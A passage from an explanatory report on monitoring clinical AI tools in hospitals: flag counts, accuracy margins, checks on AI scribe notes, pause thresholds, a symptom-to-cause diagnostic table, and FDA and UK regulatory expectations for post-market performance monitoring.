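| Correction time | Time about 30 cases | Quarterly, and after each software update |
| Accuracy at the operating point | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value | Quarterly, and after each software update |

The number of flags per day is the easiest measure to collect and often gives the first warning. The clinic with 200 scans a day averages 20 flags. Chance alone could produce about 7 to 33 flags on one day, so a rise to an average of 26 would be hard to spot from daily counts. Over a week, chance rarely takes the daily average outside 15 to 25, so the rise would probably show within a week or two. If the number of scans varies through the week, the hospital should compare whole weeks or track the share of scans flagged.

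Accuracy takes much longer to measure. As in a silent run, a month with only 2 diseased scans a day leaves a margin of error of about 8 points, so staff would spend time explaining random changes. A quarter's cases narrow the margin to about 4 points. If correction times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, timing 30 cases a quarter will usually reveal only changes of about 6 minutes or more.

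Routine checks can also come too late after a sudden change. The hospital should recheck accuracy whenever it changes a scanner, a coding system, a treatment guideline or the group of patients it serves. It should also recheck after software updates, because the vendor may have moved the threshold.

Some errors can be caught only by a person reading the output. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient with serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The doctor decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". If the doctor signs the note without noticing, correction time stays low even though the note is wrong. Her team's monitoring framework therefore also covers over-reliance, loss of skill, and the experience of staff and patients.

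The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it pause the system. *AEGIS*, a proposed scheme for governing medical AI under US and EU rules, sets limits in advance for an experimental sepsis model. It rejects any version with a sensitivity below 65%, and sends a version to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 66% or its specificity is below 60%. It tests each version on the same 4,067 patients, which allows a fair comparison but cannot detect a change in the hospital's own patients. To detect such changes, *AEGIS* uses a separate drift score with an alarm level that is also fixed in advance.

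### From symptom to likely cause

Comparing two or three measures usually narrows down a fault that no single measure can identify. If flags rise from 20 to 30 a day and the true cases among them rise from 8 to 12, the disease has probably become more common or the clinic is seeing more patients. If the true cases stay at 8, the extra flags are false positives, and the first things to check are the software version and the images or data it receives.

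| Symptom | Likely cause to check first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is steady but waits rise | Traffic intensity: more cases, fewer staff or slower reading |
| Reports are faster but treatment is no earlier | A full step later in the pathway, such as CT or clinic appointments |
| Unflagged patients wait longer but the overall average is steady | The model is flagging a larger share of cases |
| The time saved shrinks but flags and accuracy are steady | A quieter department, perhaps because of extra staff |
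| Positive predictive value falls but sensitivity is steady | The disease has become rarer |
| Positive predictive value and sensitivity fall, and fewer patients deteriorate | Treatment is preventing the predicted event |
| The AUC is steady or rising, but patients denied treatment do worse | A self-fulfilling prediction |
| Staff act on fewer flags | Too many false positives, or alerts going to the wrong people |
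| Correction time drops suddenly | A better model, or staff accepting output without checking |

The last row shows why the hospital needs to look at cases as well as numbers. Comparing 30 signed notes with their recordings would show whether the scribe has improved or the checking has become careless. The fourth row may need no action if extra staff are the cause.

### What regulators ask

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration noted that developers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. It asked for comments by December 1, 2025 on which measures people use to monitor devices, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance falls, and how clinicians' behaviour affects performance. The agency stated that the document was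 for discussion and was neither draft nor final guidance. None of the questions mentions waiting times or staff workload, though the background section lists workflow among the things that can affect a device.

The request continues a gradual change in approach. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, the agency first considered a new approval route for software that keeps learning, and has since moved towards overseeing a device throughout its life. As part of this, a manufacturer can describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies, so that it need not apply again for each one. Before the request, van Amsterdam and colleagues objected that the FDA's principles for these plans concentrate on predictive performance, and they made the same objection to the European Medicines Agency's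 paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. Monitoring that concentrates on predictive performance would miss a self-fulfilling prediction.

Handler reports that by January 2026 the FDA had signalled lighter regulation of some clinical decision support software, leaving more of the responsibility to developers and health systems. A hospital's own monitoring may then be the main check on whether those tools still work.

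In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices, including software that counts as a device, to monitor how their products perform in use and to report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Manufacturers usually cannot see a hospital's queues, so if unflagged patients started waiting longer, the regulator would probably learn of it only if the hospital had measured the wait and reported it.
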